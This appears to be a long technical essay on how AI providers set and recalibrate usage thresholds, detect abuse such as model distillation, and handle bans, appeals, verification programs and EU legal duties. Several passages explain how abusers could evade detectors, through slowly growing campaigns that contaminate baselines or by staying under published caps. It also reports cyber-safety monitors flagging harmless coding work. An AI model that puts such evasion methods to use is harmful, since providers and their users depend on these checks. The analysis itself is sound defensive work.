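One remedy for language differences is to count characters instead of tokens. Serval's French text had 18 percent more characters than the English original but 36 percent more tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer. A character cap would therefore reduce the share of French users over the limit from 2.2 to 1.5 percent. It still wouldn't treat all languages equally, because Petrov and colleagues found more than fourfold differences between some languages even when they counted characters or bytes.

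A more precise remedy is to divide each user's tokens by the ratio for their language, so that 324,000 tokens of Khmer count as 100,000. This suits an abuse limit, but it is harder to justify for a capacity cap because a token takes about the same computing power in any language. The provider should identify the language from the text itself rather than from an account setting, because a distiller could select Khmer, write in English, and get more than three times the allowance.

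Better tokenizers reduce the gap in token counts between languages. In an experiment with French and English text, Serval raised the share of French in a tokenizer's training data from zero to 25 percent, which cut French from about 1.8 times as many tokens as English to 1.17 times as many. Going from 25 to 75 percent cut French tokens by only another 2.3 percent and increased English tokens by 3.8 percent. A provider that replaces a model's tokenizer also has to retrain at least part of the model.

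Counting messages or completed tasks would remove the token penalty. However, a message limit does little to stop someone who collects long answers, and a task limit requires the provider to examine what people are doing to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

### Separate thresholds and personal baselines

Another option is to give each group its own threshold. If the provider sets a cap at the 99th percentile for each language, it flags 1 percent of each language's users. But abusers can move to the group with the highest cap. With a cap of 660 requests a day instead of 220, an abuser would need 51 accounts rather than 152 to collect a million answers in a month. For race or disability, the provider would also have to know each person's group when it applied the limit. Shekhar and colleagues note that using such information in decisions is unlawful in many settings, such as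 employment.

If a provider compares each person's use with their own past use, it doesn't need to sort people into groups. In the earlier example, where lasting differences between people made up 80 percent of the variance, one person's weekly use has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, on the log scale. A provider that wants to flag 1 percent of legitimate users each week can set each person's threshold at about 2.8 times their usual use. A Khmer speaker's high token count then no longer matters, because it raises their usual use and their threshold by the same factor. The same is true for a blind user whose software sends hundreds of requests every day.

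Personal baselines require the provider to keep a record of each person's habits, and they don't work for new accounts. They can also penalize people for changing their habits at a difficult time, such as when someone injures a hand and starts dictating. Abusers can evade them by starting at full volume, so that the baseline already includes the abuse, or by building up slowly. An account that starts at 10 messages a day and doubles its use every month reaches 640 after six months, without ever increasing 2.8 times in a single month. It is therefore safer to add personal baselines to an overall limit than to replace the limit with them.

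### Declared accommodations

A provider can also let people request different treatment, such as ignoring timing for someone who uses a switch or raising the limit for a library's address. This helps people the provider couldn't otherwise recognize, but abusers can apply too. If all 1,000 of the example chatbot's abusive accounts applied for looser limits along with 10,000 legitimate users, one applicant in 11 would be abusive, compared with one account in 10,000 overall. The provider would then have a statistical reason to watch applicants more closely than other users, even though the legitimate applicants need less scrutiny.

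Requiring proof would discourage some abusers, but disabled users would have to give medical information to a company that may also store their private conversations. Some would rather put up with the limit. It would be less intrusive to let people request a specific change, such as ignoring the timing of their messages, without giving a reason. An abuser who obtained that change would still face limits on volume and checks on content, but the provider would lose one of its better signals of automation for every account that asked.

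## Changes in ordinary use over time

A threshold reflects ordinary use during the weeks when the provider measured it. That use changes as people find new uses for the model, the provider releases better models, and students go on vacation. The formula for the share of a group that exceeds a shared cap also applies to a population that changes over time. If everyone on the example chatbot starts sending 50 percent more messages a day, *m* is 1.5, and a threshold of 220 flags 0.36 percent of ordinary accounts instead of 0.1 percent, or 36,000 people a day instead of 10,000.

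More accounts can exceed a fixed limit even if the typical user's behavior doesn't change. If the median stays at 10 messages but the standard deviation on the log scale grows from 1 to 1.2, five times as many accounts exceed 220.

### How AI use has changed

Claude Code's heaviest use grew in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the agent works on each turn before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed near 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. An operator that checked only the median would have missed the change. A 25-minute limit would have flagged fewer than one turn in 1,000 in late September, but by early January, one turn in 1,000 ran at least 20 minutes past that limit.

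The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. An influx of beginners can lower a high percentile even if no existing customer does less.

Prompts have also grown longer. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. The input limit of 5,100 tokens calculated earlier from WildChat would be below OpenRouter's average prompt. (The comparison is rough, since a prompt can include the whole conversation so far.)

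Programming caused most of this growth. Programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short. Programming's share of all tokens also rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent during 2025. If a provider responded by raising a single input limit for everyone, the new limit would be far too loose for people who only chat.

OpenRouter's total traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Much of the growth presumably comes from new customers, so the totals don't show how much any one customer uses. But a baseline from early 2024 would leave out most of these new customers.

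Coding agents also change what a message count measures. The sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes averaged more than nine user requests, with a 99th percentile of 137, compared with 2.5 turns per conversation in WildChat. The agent took about eight steps per request. If a provider counts every step as a message, a programmer who makes 28 requests in a day exceeds a cap of 220. *CacheWise* (2026) found that coding agents read about 21 times as much text per token written as chatbots do, so an anomaly detector trained on chat might treat nearly all coding-agent users as outliers.

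GitHub had set session and weekly limits for its coding assistant, Copilot, that most users wouldn't reach. By the spring of 2026, more customers were reaching limits, and a handful of requests could cost more than the price of a plan. GitHub gave these reasons when it tightened the limits and paused new sign-ups. It then switched to billing by usage. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same (GitHub, 2026). Tighter limits made sense because computing power was short, but a limit meant to catch abuse should have been loosened, since long agent sessions had become ordinary.

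Other changes are temporary. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a study chatbot for a university course. Its two busiest days in early September 2024 had 16 and 19 requests, but it received 92 on the day of the first exam. A limit based on the first two weeks would have blocked students when they most wanted help.

School calendars affect much larger services too. Anthropic (2026) compared a week of Claude use in February 2026 with earlier data. PPC Land reports that coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent of conversations. The drop was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and 5 points where school was in session. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had also brought in many first-time users, so two unrelated events changed the baseline at about the same time.

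The subjects of users' requests can change even when volume is steady. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). This shift wouldn't affect a message cap, but a detector that compares topics with last autumn's would classify the whole customer base as unusual.

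### Calibration decay in a real chat log

Khilar measured the effect of such changes on the group detectors described earlier. With thresholds set once, on early weeks of WildChat, the detectors raised alarms in 12 percent of later weeks that contained no campaign, rather than the intended 1 percent.

An earlier test compared ways of setting the threshold for an intended false alarm rate of 5 percent. It used groups of 100 or 500 accounts from eight later weeks.

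| Method | False alarms, 100 accounts | False alarms, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Threshold set from recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Recent weeks, with a lagged reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Using recent data fixed the problem for the small groups but not for the large ones. One likely reason is that chance differences between users average out in a large group, so a small change in everyone's habits stands out more. An outdated threshold can therefore perform worse with more data.

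Ordinary users also became more alike. Khilar measured the strongest pattern shared by many accounts in a week, then divided it by the strongest pattern left after shuffling the queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 means that users are no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, which ended in April 2024, and 2.22 in the 17 weeks from May to September. The two periods come from different releases of WildChat, so some of the increase may come from how the data were collected. When ordinary users are more coordinated, a campaign has to be more distinctive to stand out. Khilar advises providers to measure this ratio on their own traffic and to expect about twice the intended number of false alarms even after careful calibration.

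### Rolling windows and lagged references

The simplest fix is a *rolling window*, which regularly recalculates the threshold from the most recent days or weeks. Suppose the operator sets the example chatbot's threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the past eight weeks, and use rises by 50 percent overnight.

| Weeks since the change | Threshold, messages a day | Ordinary accounts flagged a day |
|---|---|---|
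| 0 | 220 | 36,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 257 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 286 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 330 | 10,000 |

The threshold fully reflects a change in ordinary use once the window contains only data from after the change. A two-week window would reach that point in two weeks, but it would rely on fewer records and be more sensitive to unusual weeks. The method assumes that the coming week will resemble the recent past.

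Cloudflare bases its recommendations on seven days of data, and customers can fetch them automatically to keep their limits up to date. A full week includes every day of the week, which matters because work questions to Claude fall off at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). But a week during spring break would produce a threshold that is too low when students return. An operator could instead use the same weeks of the previous year if its service hasn't changed much since then, but few AI services meet that condition.

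Khilar's detectors use a *lagged reference*, comparing each week with the four weeks before it instead of with one fixed period. The past weeks that determine the threshold are also each compared with their own preceding four. If programming's share of queries grows by one percentage point a month, it is one point above its January level in February and five points above it in June. But it is always one point higher than the month before, so the threshold remains valid.

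This assumes that usage changes at a steady pace. A sudden change, such as the release of a popular model, can still cause false alarms until the new pattern enters the reference about a month later. For message counts, dividing each account's count by last month's median would cancel out growth that affects all accounts equally. The same method would not cancel out the growth in Claude Code's longest turns, because the median turn length barely changed.

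### Detecting a change with CUSUM

An operator may prefer to keep a threshold until there is good evidence that it is out of date. The cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

- *x*(*t*) is this week's deviation from the expected value, in standard deviations. The operator might track the median number of messages or the share of accounts above a certain level.
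- *k* is an allowance subtracted each week so that random variation doesn't build up.
- The method signals a change when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4, and the deviations over six weeks are 1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8. The sum goes to 0.6, 1.0, 2.1, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.1, so the method signals a change in the sixth week, although no single week was two standard deviations from normal. The operator can then discard the older data and build a new baseline.

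If weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, these settings give a false signal about once every six or seven years and detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation in about eight weeks on average. A lower *h* would detect shifts sooner but give more false signals. The method also assumes the operator already knows the normal level, and it will respond to an exam season as readily as to permanent growth.

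### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the threshold from its own errors. Recall that an operator using conformal p-values flags an account whose p-value is at or below the intended false positive rate. When the baseline is out of date, that produces too many flags or too few. The adaptive method replaces the intended rate with a working rate that changes after each test:

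a(t + 1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t))

- *a* is the false positive rate the operator wants.
- *a*(*t*) is the working rate at time *t*.
- *err*(*t*) is 1 if the test made an error and 0 if it didn't. Here an error means flagging a legitimate account.
- *g* is the step size.

With a target of 1 percent and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, one false flag lowers the working rate from 1 percent to 0.505 percent. It then takes 99 tests without a flag to bring the rate back. Customers tested a moment apart could therefore face quite different thresholds. A large service can avoid this by updating once a day and using the share of accounts flagged that day as *err*. That share is much less noisy than a single test result, so the service can take larger steps.

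In the next table, use of the example chatbot has just risen by 50 percent. The operator keeps its old baseline, wants to flag 1 percent of accounts, and sets *g* at 0.2.

| Day | Working rate | Threshold, messages a day | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 102 | 2.74% |
| 2 | 0.65% | 120 | 1.89% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 134 | 1.43% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 143 | 1.20% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 149 | 1.09% |

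On the second day, the working rate is 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 2.74), or 0.65 percent. The threshold approaches 154, the new 99th percentile. In five days the method makes most of an adjustment that would take weeks with a long rolling window.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predicted ranges for stock market volatility that were meant to be right 90 percent of the time. It stayed close to that rate on all 12 stocks they examined. For some stocks, the ordinary method was wrong far too often during certain periods, as it was for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès advise larger steps when conditions change quickly, although these make the threshold less stable.

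The method requires no assumptions about how the data behave, but its guarantee is correspondingly weak. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the guarantee applies on average over the whole stream of data. A detector could flag too many people during exams and too few in the summer and still meet it. The average can also take a long time to settle. With a target of 1 percent and a step of 0.005, the proof guarantees an average within half a percentage point of the target only after about 40,000 tests. A chatbot that tests 10 million accounts a day would get there in about six minutes, but a detector that produces one score a week would take more than 750 years.

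A more serious difficulty for abuse limits is that the provider has to know which flags were errors. A stock's actual volatility is known by the next day, but a provider may never learn whether an account was abusive. It could treat every flag as an error, since most flags are false when abuse is rare, but then the method would keep the total number of flags constant. If the extra flags on the first day in the table had come from a wave of abusive accounts, the threshold would have risen in the same way, and most of those accounts would soon have gone unflagged.

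### Demand hidden by a cap

A cap that blocks people also affects the data the provider uses to set the next cap. Suppose the cap is set at the 99.9th percentile of daily use, which is 220 messages. If demand then grows by 50 percent, the true 99.9th percentile is 330, but the logs will never show more than 220. Microsoft had this problem each time it reconsidered Bing Chat's limits.

Leaving flagged accounts out of the baseline lowers the example chatbot's threshold from 220 to 178, and the error grows each time the provider repeats it. The next two baselines would lower the threshold to 156 and then 142, even if people's habits stayed the same.

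Raising a cap reveals some of the demand it had hidden. Anthropic's temporary 50 percent increase in Claude Code's weekly quota gave it four months of data on how subscribers behave under a higher limit. But everyone received the increase at once, so Anthropic had no comparison group to show how usage would have changed without it. The offer itself may also have changed people's habits. paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, argues that a promotion lasting that long is effectively the product.

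Quota resets also make usage records harder to interpret. *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI reset everyone's weekly Codex quota six times in two weeks in July 2026. How much a user gained from a reset depended on how much quota they had already used and how soon their week would have ended anyway. An analyst who assumed one allowance per week would therefore misjudge how much quota each user had.

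Statisticians use the *Kaplan-Meier estimate* to combine such incomplete records with complete ones. In a medical trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends, so researchers know only that each survived at least that long. Similarly, the provider knows only that an account at its cap wanted at least that many messages. To calculate the estimate, the provider takes the accounts that were free to continue at each level of use, finds the share that did, and multiplies these shares together.

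Suppose 1,000 accounts have a cap of 100 messages and another 1,000 have a cap of 300. In each group, 100 accounts reach 100 messages. The cap stops those in the first group, but 20 of those in the second go on to reach 300.

- Of all 2,000 accounts, 200 reach 100 messages, or 10 percent.
- Of the 100 accounts that are free to continue, 20 reach 300, or 20 percent.
- The estimated share that would reach 300 is 10 percent of 20 percent, which is 2 percent.

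A simple count would give 20 accounts in 2,000, or 1 percent. The estimate is correct only if the caps are unrelated to demand. If the second group paid for a higher cap because they expected to need it, their use would overstate what the others would do. The method also can't estimate demand above the highest cap.

The provider can satisfy the first condition by giving a higher cap to a random group of accounts. In the example chatbot, it could raise the cap from 220 to 1,000 messages a day for 1 percent of accounts, which is 100,000. After a 50 percent rise in use, about 360 of these accounts would exceed 220 messages a day and about 100 would exceed 330. The provider could then estimate the new 99.9th percentile as 330, with a standard error of about 10.

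About ten of the chatbot's 1,000 abusive accounts would also get the higher cap, a minor problem if other checks still apply to them. The larger problem is that people who don't know about the higher cap may keep rationing their messages, while telling them may encourage them to send more. The provider should probably run the experiment for several weeks and track how use changes.

### Slow contamination of the baseline

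A baseline that keeps learning from new traffic can also learn from abuse. When an abuse campaign grows gradually, each week looks much like the weeks before it. Rubinstein and colleagues studied this problem in 2009 in detectors that monitor network traffic. This kind of gradual attack is often called a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up.

Khilar tested campaigns that grew during the weeks used for calibration. On the later weeks of WildChat, detection rates fell from 98 to 32 percent for the direction-only detector, from 80 to 2 percent for the first detector, and from 89 percent to zero for the version that checks several groups. Khilar considers such growth during calibration the most serious threat found to every detector in the study.

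An abuse campaign that contaminates the historical data becomes harder to detect for two reasons. It shifts the reference toward itself, so its traffic looks closer to normal. It also raises the past weekly scores used to set the threshold. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1 percent of weeks is set at the 99th percentile of past scores, so contaminated weeks can determine it once they make up more than 1 percent of the history. With fewer than 100 weeks of data, a single contaminated week exceeds that share.

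One defense is to keep a *frozen copy* of the reference from a period the provider has checked carefully, and test new traffic against it as well. A campaign that starts later can't alter the copy. In the development weeks, slow growth had cut the first detector's detection rate from 95 to 12 percent, and a frozen reference raised it to 44 percent. But false alarms rose to 5.2 percent, because the copy didn't reflect legitimate changes in use either. Khilar also tried to detect slow campaigns from a growing gap between scores against the frozen and lagged references, but this worked only 3 percent of the time because ordinary drift widens the same gap.

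A provider can also end the reference period some time before the present, to give investigators time to find abuse and remove it from the data. In Lee's simulation, the few distillation sessions that received a label typically got it after about 90 days. But a three-month-old reference would have missed nearly all of the growth in Claude Code's longest turns.

Another defense is to audit the threshold. The provider records every change, measures how far the threshold has moved from the frozen copy, and investigates unusually large moves. Reviewers can check which accounts caused a rise. If thousands of long-standing customers in many countries are using the service more, the rise is probably real. If most of it comes from accounts opened last month, the provider should keep the old threshold until it knows more. Each audit could also include a review of a limited number of the highest-scoring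 records, as Bashari and colleagues recommend for a new baseline.

A provider could also limit how far the threshold may rise without human approval, but it is hard to choose a rate that allows for real growth and still stops manipulation. Claude Code's 99.9th percentile rose by about 4 percent a week for 15 weeks. If automatic increases had been capped at 2 percent a week, a threshold of 25 minutes would have reached about 34 minutes, short of the 45 needed to match ordinary use. A 4 percent cap would have kept up, but it could also let a contaminated threshold grow to nearly eight times its original level in a year, so a provider that allows this rate also needs a limit on the total rise between audits.

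## What happens after a limit is crossed

A wrongly flagged customer may wait an extra ten seconds for an answer or lose their account for good, depending on what the provider does next. The rule described earlier weighs the harm of missing an abuser against the harm of flagging a legitimate user, and both harms depend on the provider's response. A suspension stops abuse from that account but can seriously harm an innocent customer, while a delay does much less to limit abuse and much less harm to the customer.

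Suppose that on the example chatbot, wrongly suspending a customer does as much harm as suspending an abuser prevents. The rule then gives a suspension threshold of 836 messages a day. An identity check might prevent half as much harm as a suspension but do only 1/200 as much harm to a legitimate customer. The ratio of harm prevented to harm done is then 100 to 1, and the threshold for the check is 211 messages a day. The operator could reasonably use both thresholds.

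### The range of responses

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Cost to an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some worry | Almost none, and it reveals that the provider has noticed |
| Delay | Slower work | Little, unless the campaign is in a hurry |
| Weaker model | Worse answers, perhaps without knowing why | High for someone who wants the best model |
| Identity check | Less privacy, and exclusion for people without the right documents | A false or borrowed identity for each account |
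| Human review | A stranger may read private conversations | A greater chance of suspension |
| Suspension | Lost work, sometimes for a whole company | The price of another account |

OpenAI responds in stages, according to its developer guide *Safety checks*. It may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model.

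Developers can label each user's requests with a *safety identifier*, a code that lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious biology and chemistry requests, and it can't undo them. A developer could help a wrongly blocked user by issuing a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

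OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a customer can lose access to certain models for seven days when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", but it doesn't give the thresholds' values. Customers can ask support staff to restore access sooner. If a company doesn't use safety identifiers, one employee's activity may cause everyone there to lose access.

A flag can also slow down a user's other work. If OpenAI's systems flag many of an account's requests as risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. New risky requests prolong the checks. OpenAI tells users that a notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules, and it may offer to retry the request with a faster but less capable model.

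An identity check gives the provider some new evidence, but failing to complete one is only a weak sign of abuse. Suppose the provider of the example chatbot asks 10,000 legitimate users and 600 abusers to verify themselves, and 90 percent of the legitimate users and 20 percent of the abusers do so. That leaves 1,000 legitimate users and 480 abusers unverified. If the provider suspended all of them, about two-thirds of the suspended users would be legitimate.

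An abuser loses even less from a suspension if the account belongs to someone else. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Suspending the whole account would also cut off its owner, so canceling the stolen key and telling the owner would do less damage.

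Providers also have to decide how quickly to act. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators review what an abuser was doing and, where they can, identify who was responsible before banning the accounts. An investigation can uncover related accounts that an immediate ban would miss, but the abuse may continue in the meantime.

### Adding a second stage

At a threshold of 220 messages, the example chatbot flags roughly 10,000 legitimate accounts and 600 abusive ones each day. Suppose reviewers examine all of them, correctly confirming 95 percent of the abusive accounts as abusive and wrongly confirming 2 percent of the legitimate ones.

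| Stage | Abusive accounts | Legitimate accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the threshold | 600 | 10,000 | 5.7% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 570 | 200 | 74% |

The calculation is easiest to follow as odds, the number of abusive accounts for each legitimate one:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of abusers confirmed / share of legitimate users confirmed)

The odds start at 600/10,000, or 0.06. Dividing 95 percent by 2 percent gives 47.5, and multiplying the starting odds by 47.5 gives odds of 2.85 after review, which is a precision of 74 percent.

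Precision depends much more on how often reviewers wrongly confirm legitimate users than on how many abusers they recognize. If reviewers recognized every abuser, precision would rise only to 75 percent. If they wrongly confirmed 10 percent of legitimate users, perhaps because they were tired and trusted the flag, precision would fall to 36 percent. It would reach 95 percent only if they wrongly confirmed no more than about 0.3 percent of legitimate users.

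This improvement takes 10,600 reviews a day, which at five minutes each is full-time work for about 110 people. The operator could get the same precision without reviews by suspending only accounts above 836 messages, but it would then catch 139 abusive accounts instead of 570. Compared with that limit, the reviews catch 431 more abusive accounts, or about one for every 25 reviews, and lead to 152 more wrongful suspensions.

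Reviewers need evidence beyond the measurement that triggered the limit. A reviewer who sees only that an account sent 300 messages can't tell someone distilling the model from a translator with 200 pages left. Payment records or the content of the messages might settle the question, but checking them intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy.

Repeated reviews also put people who use the service heavily all year at risk. If a legitimate user crosses the threshold on 50 days, and each review has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly confirming abuse, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The operator can largely avoid this by recording which accounts it has cleared and reviewing them again only when something other than volume changes. Cleared accounts would then be more valuable to abusers, who might try to buy them.

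### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversals. OpenAI and Google don't appear to publish comparable figures for their AI services. The latest counts come from Anthropic (2026), and the counts for late 2025 come from its January update. The older counts come from Anthropic (2025) and a later update that August.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
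|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans increased nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The counts may also cover different violations, since the 2025 updates mention only the usage policy, while the 2026 updates also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. Because the figures combine bans for many reasons, they can't show how well any particular threshold works.

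Reversals in early 2026 amounted to only 0.4 percent of bans, but the share of bans that were wrong is probably higher. Some wrongly banned people never appeal. A person with a free account may simply switch to another chatbot, and Anthropic requires people to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which some may not realize they can do. Other legitimate users appeal and lose, perhaps because a reviewer sees the same unusual behavior that led to the ban. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the number of wrongful bans would be

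wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If half of wrongly banned users appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, 42,000 reversals imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9 percent of all bans. If only 10 percent appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the figure is 840,000, or 7.4 percent. Reviewers presumably also reinstate some abusers by mistake, which would make both estimates too high.

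Fake accounts also make the overall percentage of bans reversed look smaller. If programs had created 10 million of the banned accounts in bulk, reversals would be 3 percent of the remaining 1.4 million bans. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the banned accounts were created this way.

Individual cases are hard to verify because the provider has most of the evidence. In April 2026, alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, described a suspension that affected about 70 people at an agricultural technology company. Each person received an email with a link to an individual appeal form, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. They learned that the whole company had lost access only after colleagues talked to each other. According to alpinisme, even the company's account administrators had received no warning, and no reply had arrived more than a day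 later.

In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber describes losing several days of study and personal projects while an appeal went unanswered. The subscriber suspected a technical fault because others had reported account problems at about the same time. The post doesn't prove that the suspension was a mistake, but it shows how a slow appeal can harm an innocent user. If a company with 70 users is suspended for a day, it loses 70 person-days of access, even if the provider later reverses the suspension.

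### Verified access for unusual work

Some customers regularly make requests that look dangerous, and appealing after each block would help them little. In February 2026, OpenAI began a program that lets security professionals verify themselves in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to exploit them.

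The program accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. When automated monitors flagged a request, OpenAI rerouted it to an older model, GPT-5.2. At first, some users found out only by investigating. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber says they noticed that Codex had become slower, turned on its logs, and found the older model's name. The subscriber later reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying it planned to add notices.

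By April, Codex did notify users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from programmers whose apparently harmless work set off the monitors. One was reorganizing the code for a user interface, and another was preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. Code that handles logins or cookies was a common trigger, probably because attackers often try to steal both. Vaughan concludes that false positives are frequent enough to affect everyday programming, but the complaints can't establish a rate without the number of people whose work wasn't flagged.

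Vaughan suggests adding a note to each project explaining that its security work is defensive. This may help, but an attacker can write the same note, so a monitor that relied on it would be easy to evade. Verification provides evidence that is harder to fake.

OpenAI has since made its monitoring stricter. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it reports that the safeguards on the Sol version block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users. "Potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate security work, so the safeguards may not stop ten times as many attacks.

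The verification program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as the usual choice for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on a company's own systems and for developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

The tiers differ greatly for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits. With Blue access it complied with 2.0 percent, while a specialized model available through Red complied with 95 percent. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a legitimate independent tester gains almost nothing from verification for this work, at least with GPT-5.6 Sol.

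Others can't qualify even for Blue. OpenAI excludes people under 18 and those in regions where the program isn't available. Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approved organizations can't extend their access to customers, so a company that builds a security product on OpenAI's models has to seek access for them through a separate partner program.

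Verification also produces false positives. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and still being ineligible. Anthropic had immediately accepted the researcher into its own program. The programs may have different rules, but the researcher couldn't find out which rule was the problem.

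OpenAI has admitted to a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue. After correcting it, the company removed an unspecified number of individual accounts from the program and apologized. Users who received an email about the removal had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has similar restrictions. It offers three tiers but currently limits individual applicants to one, Defense Access. According to an email to a customer, reproduced by Fintable (2026), approved users may still encounter false positives and can send Anthropic the details for review. Approval doesn't cover some work, such as developing ransomware.

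### Legal duties in Europe

Under Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or violates its terms must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, which can't be fully automated.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. In deciding whether to suspend someone, the platform must consider how many abusive items the user provided, what share of the user's total content they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended.

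A provider deciding whether to suspend a user needs to consider both the number of flagged messages and their share of the user's total. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one message in 1,000. Someone who sends 300 messages a day will collect about nine false flags in 30 days, while someone who sends ten a day will usually collect none. A rule that suspends anyone with five flags a month would therefore often suspend the heavy user, although the false positive rate per message is the same for both. But a rule based only on the share would let an abuser hide harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones.

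These duties probably don't cover most chatbot conversations. Articles 20 and 23 apply to online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is normally private. Features for publishing conversations or sharing custom chatbots are more likely to be covered. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the law covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. Even on a covered service, Article 20 might not apply to a suspension based only on the number of messages a user sends, since that decision isn't about their content.

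Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone from personal data, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It applies whether or not the service is a platform. Losing access to a free chatbot for an hour probably isn't significant enough, but a permanent ban might be for a freelance programmer who depends on the service for income.

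The article allows such decisions in some cases, including when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the provider must still let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. The article may not apply if a human reviews the case before suspension, but only if the reviewer actually makes the decision. A reviewer who approves every flag in a few seconds adds little legal protection and does little to reduce wrongful suspensions.

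### Whether to publish thresholds

When a provider publishes its threshold, customers can plan around the limit and contest decisions. A suspended customer can point out, for example, that the provider counted retries as new messages. Someone accused only of "suspicious activity" has nothing specific to dispute.

Abusers who stay just below a published threshold escape detection, but they send fewer messages. If every abusive account above 220 messages a day on the example chatbot dropped to 220, the average for all 1,000 abusive accounts would fall 61 percent, from about 467 messages a day to about 181. To send as many messages as before, the abusers would need about 2.6 times as many accounts.

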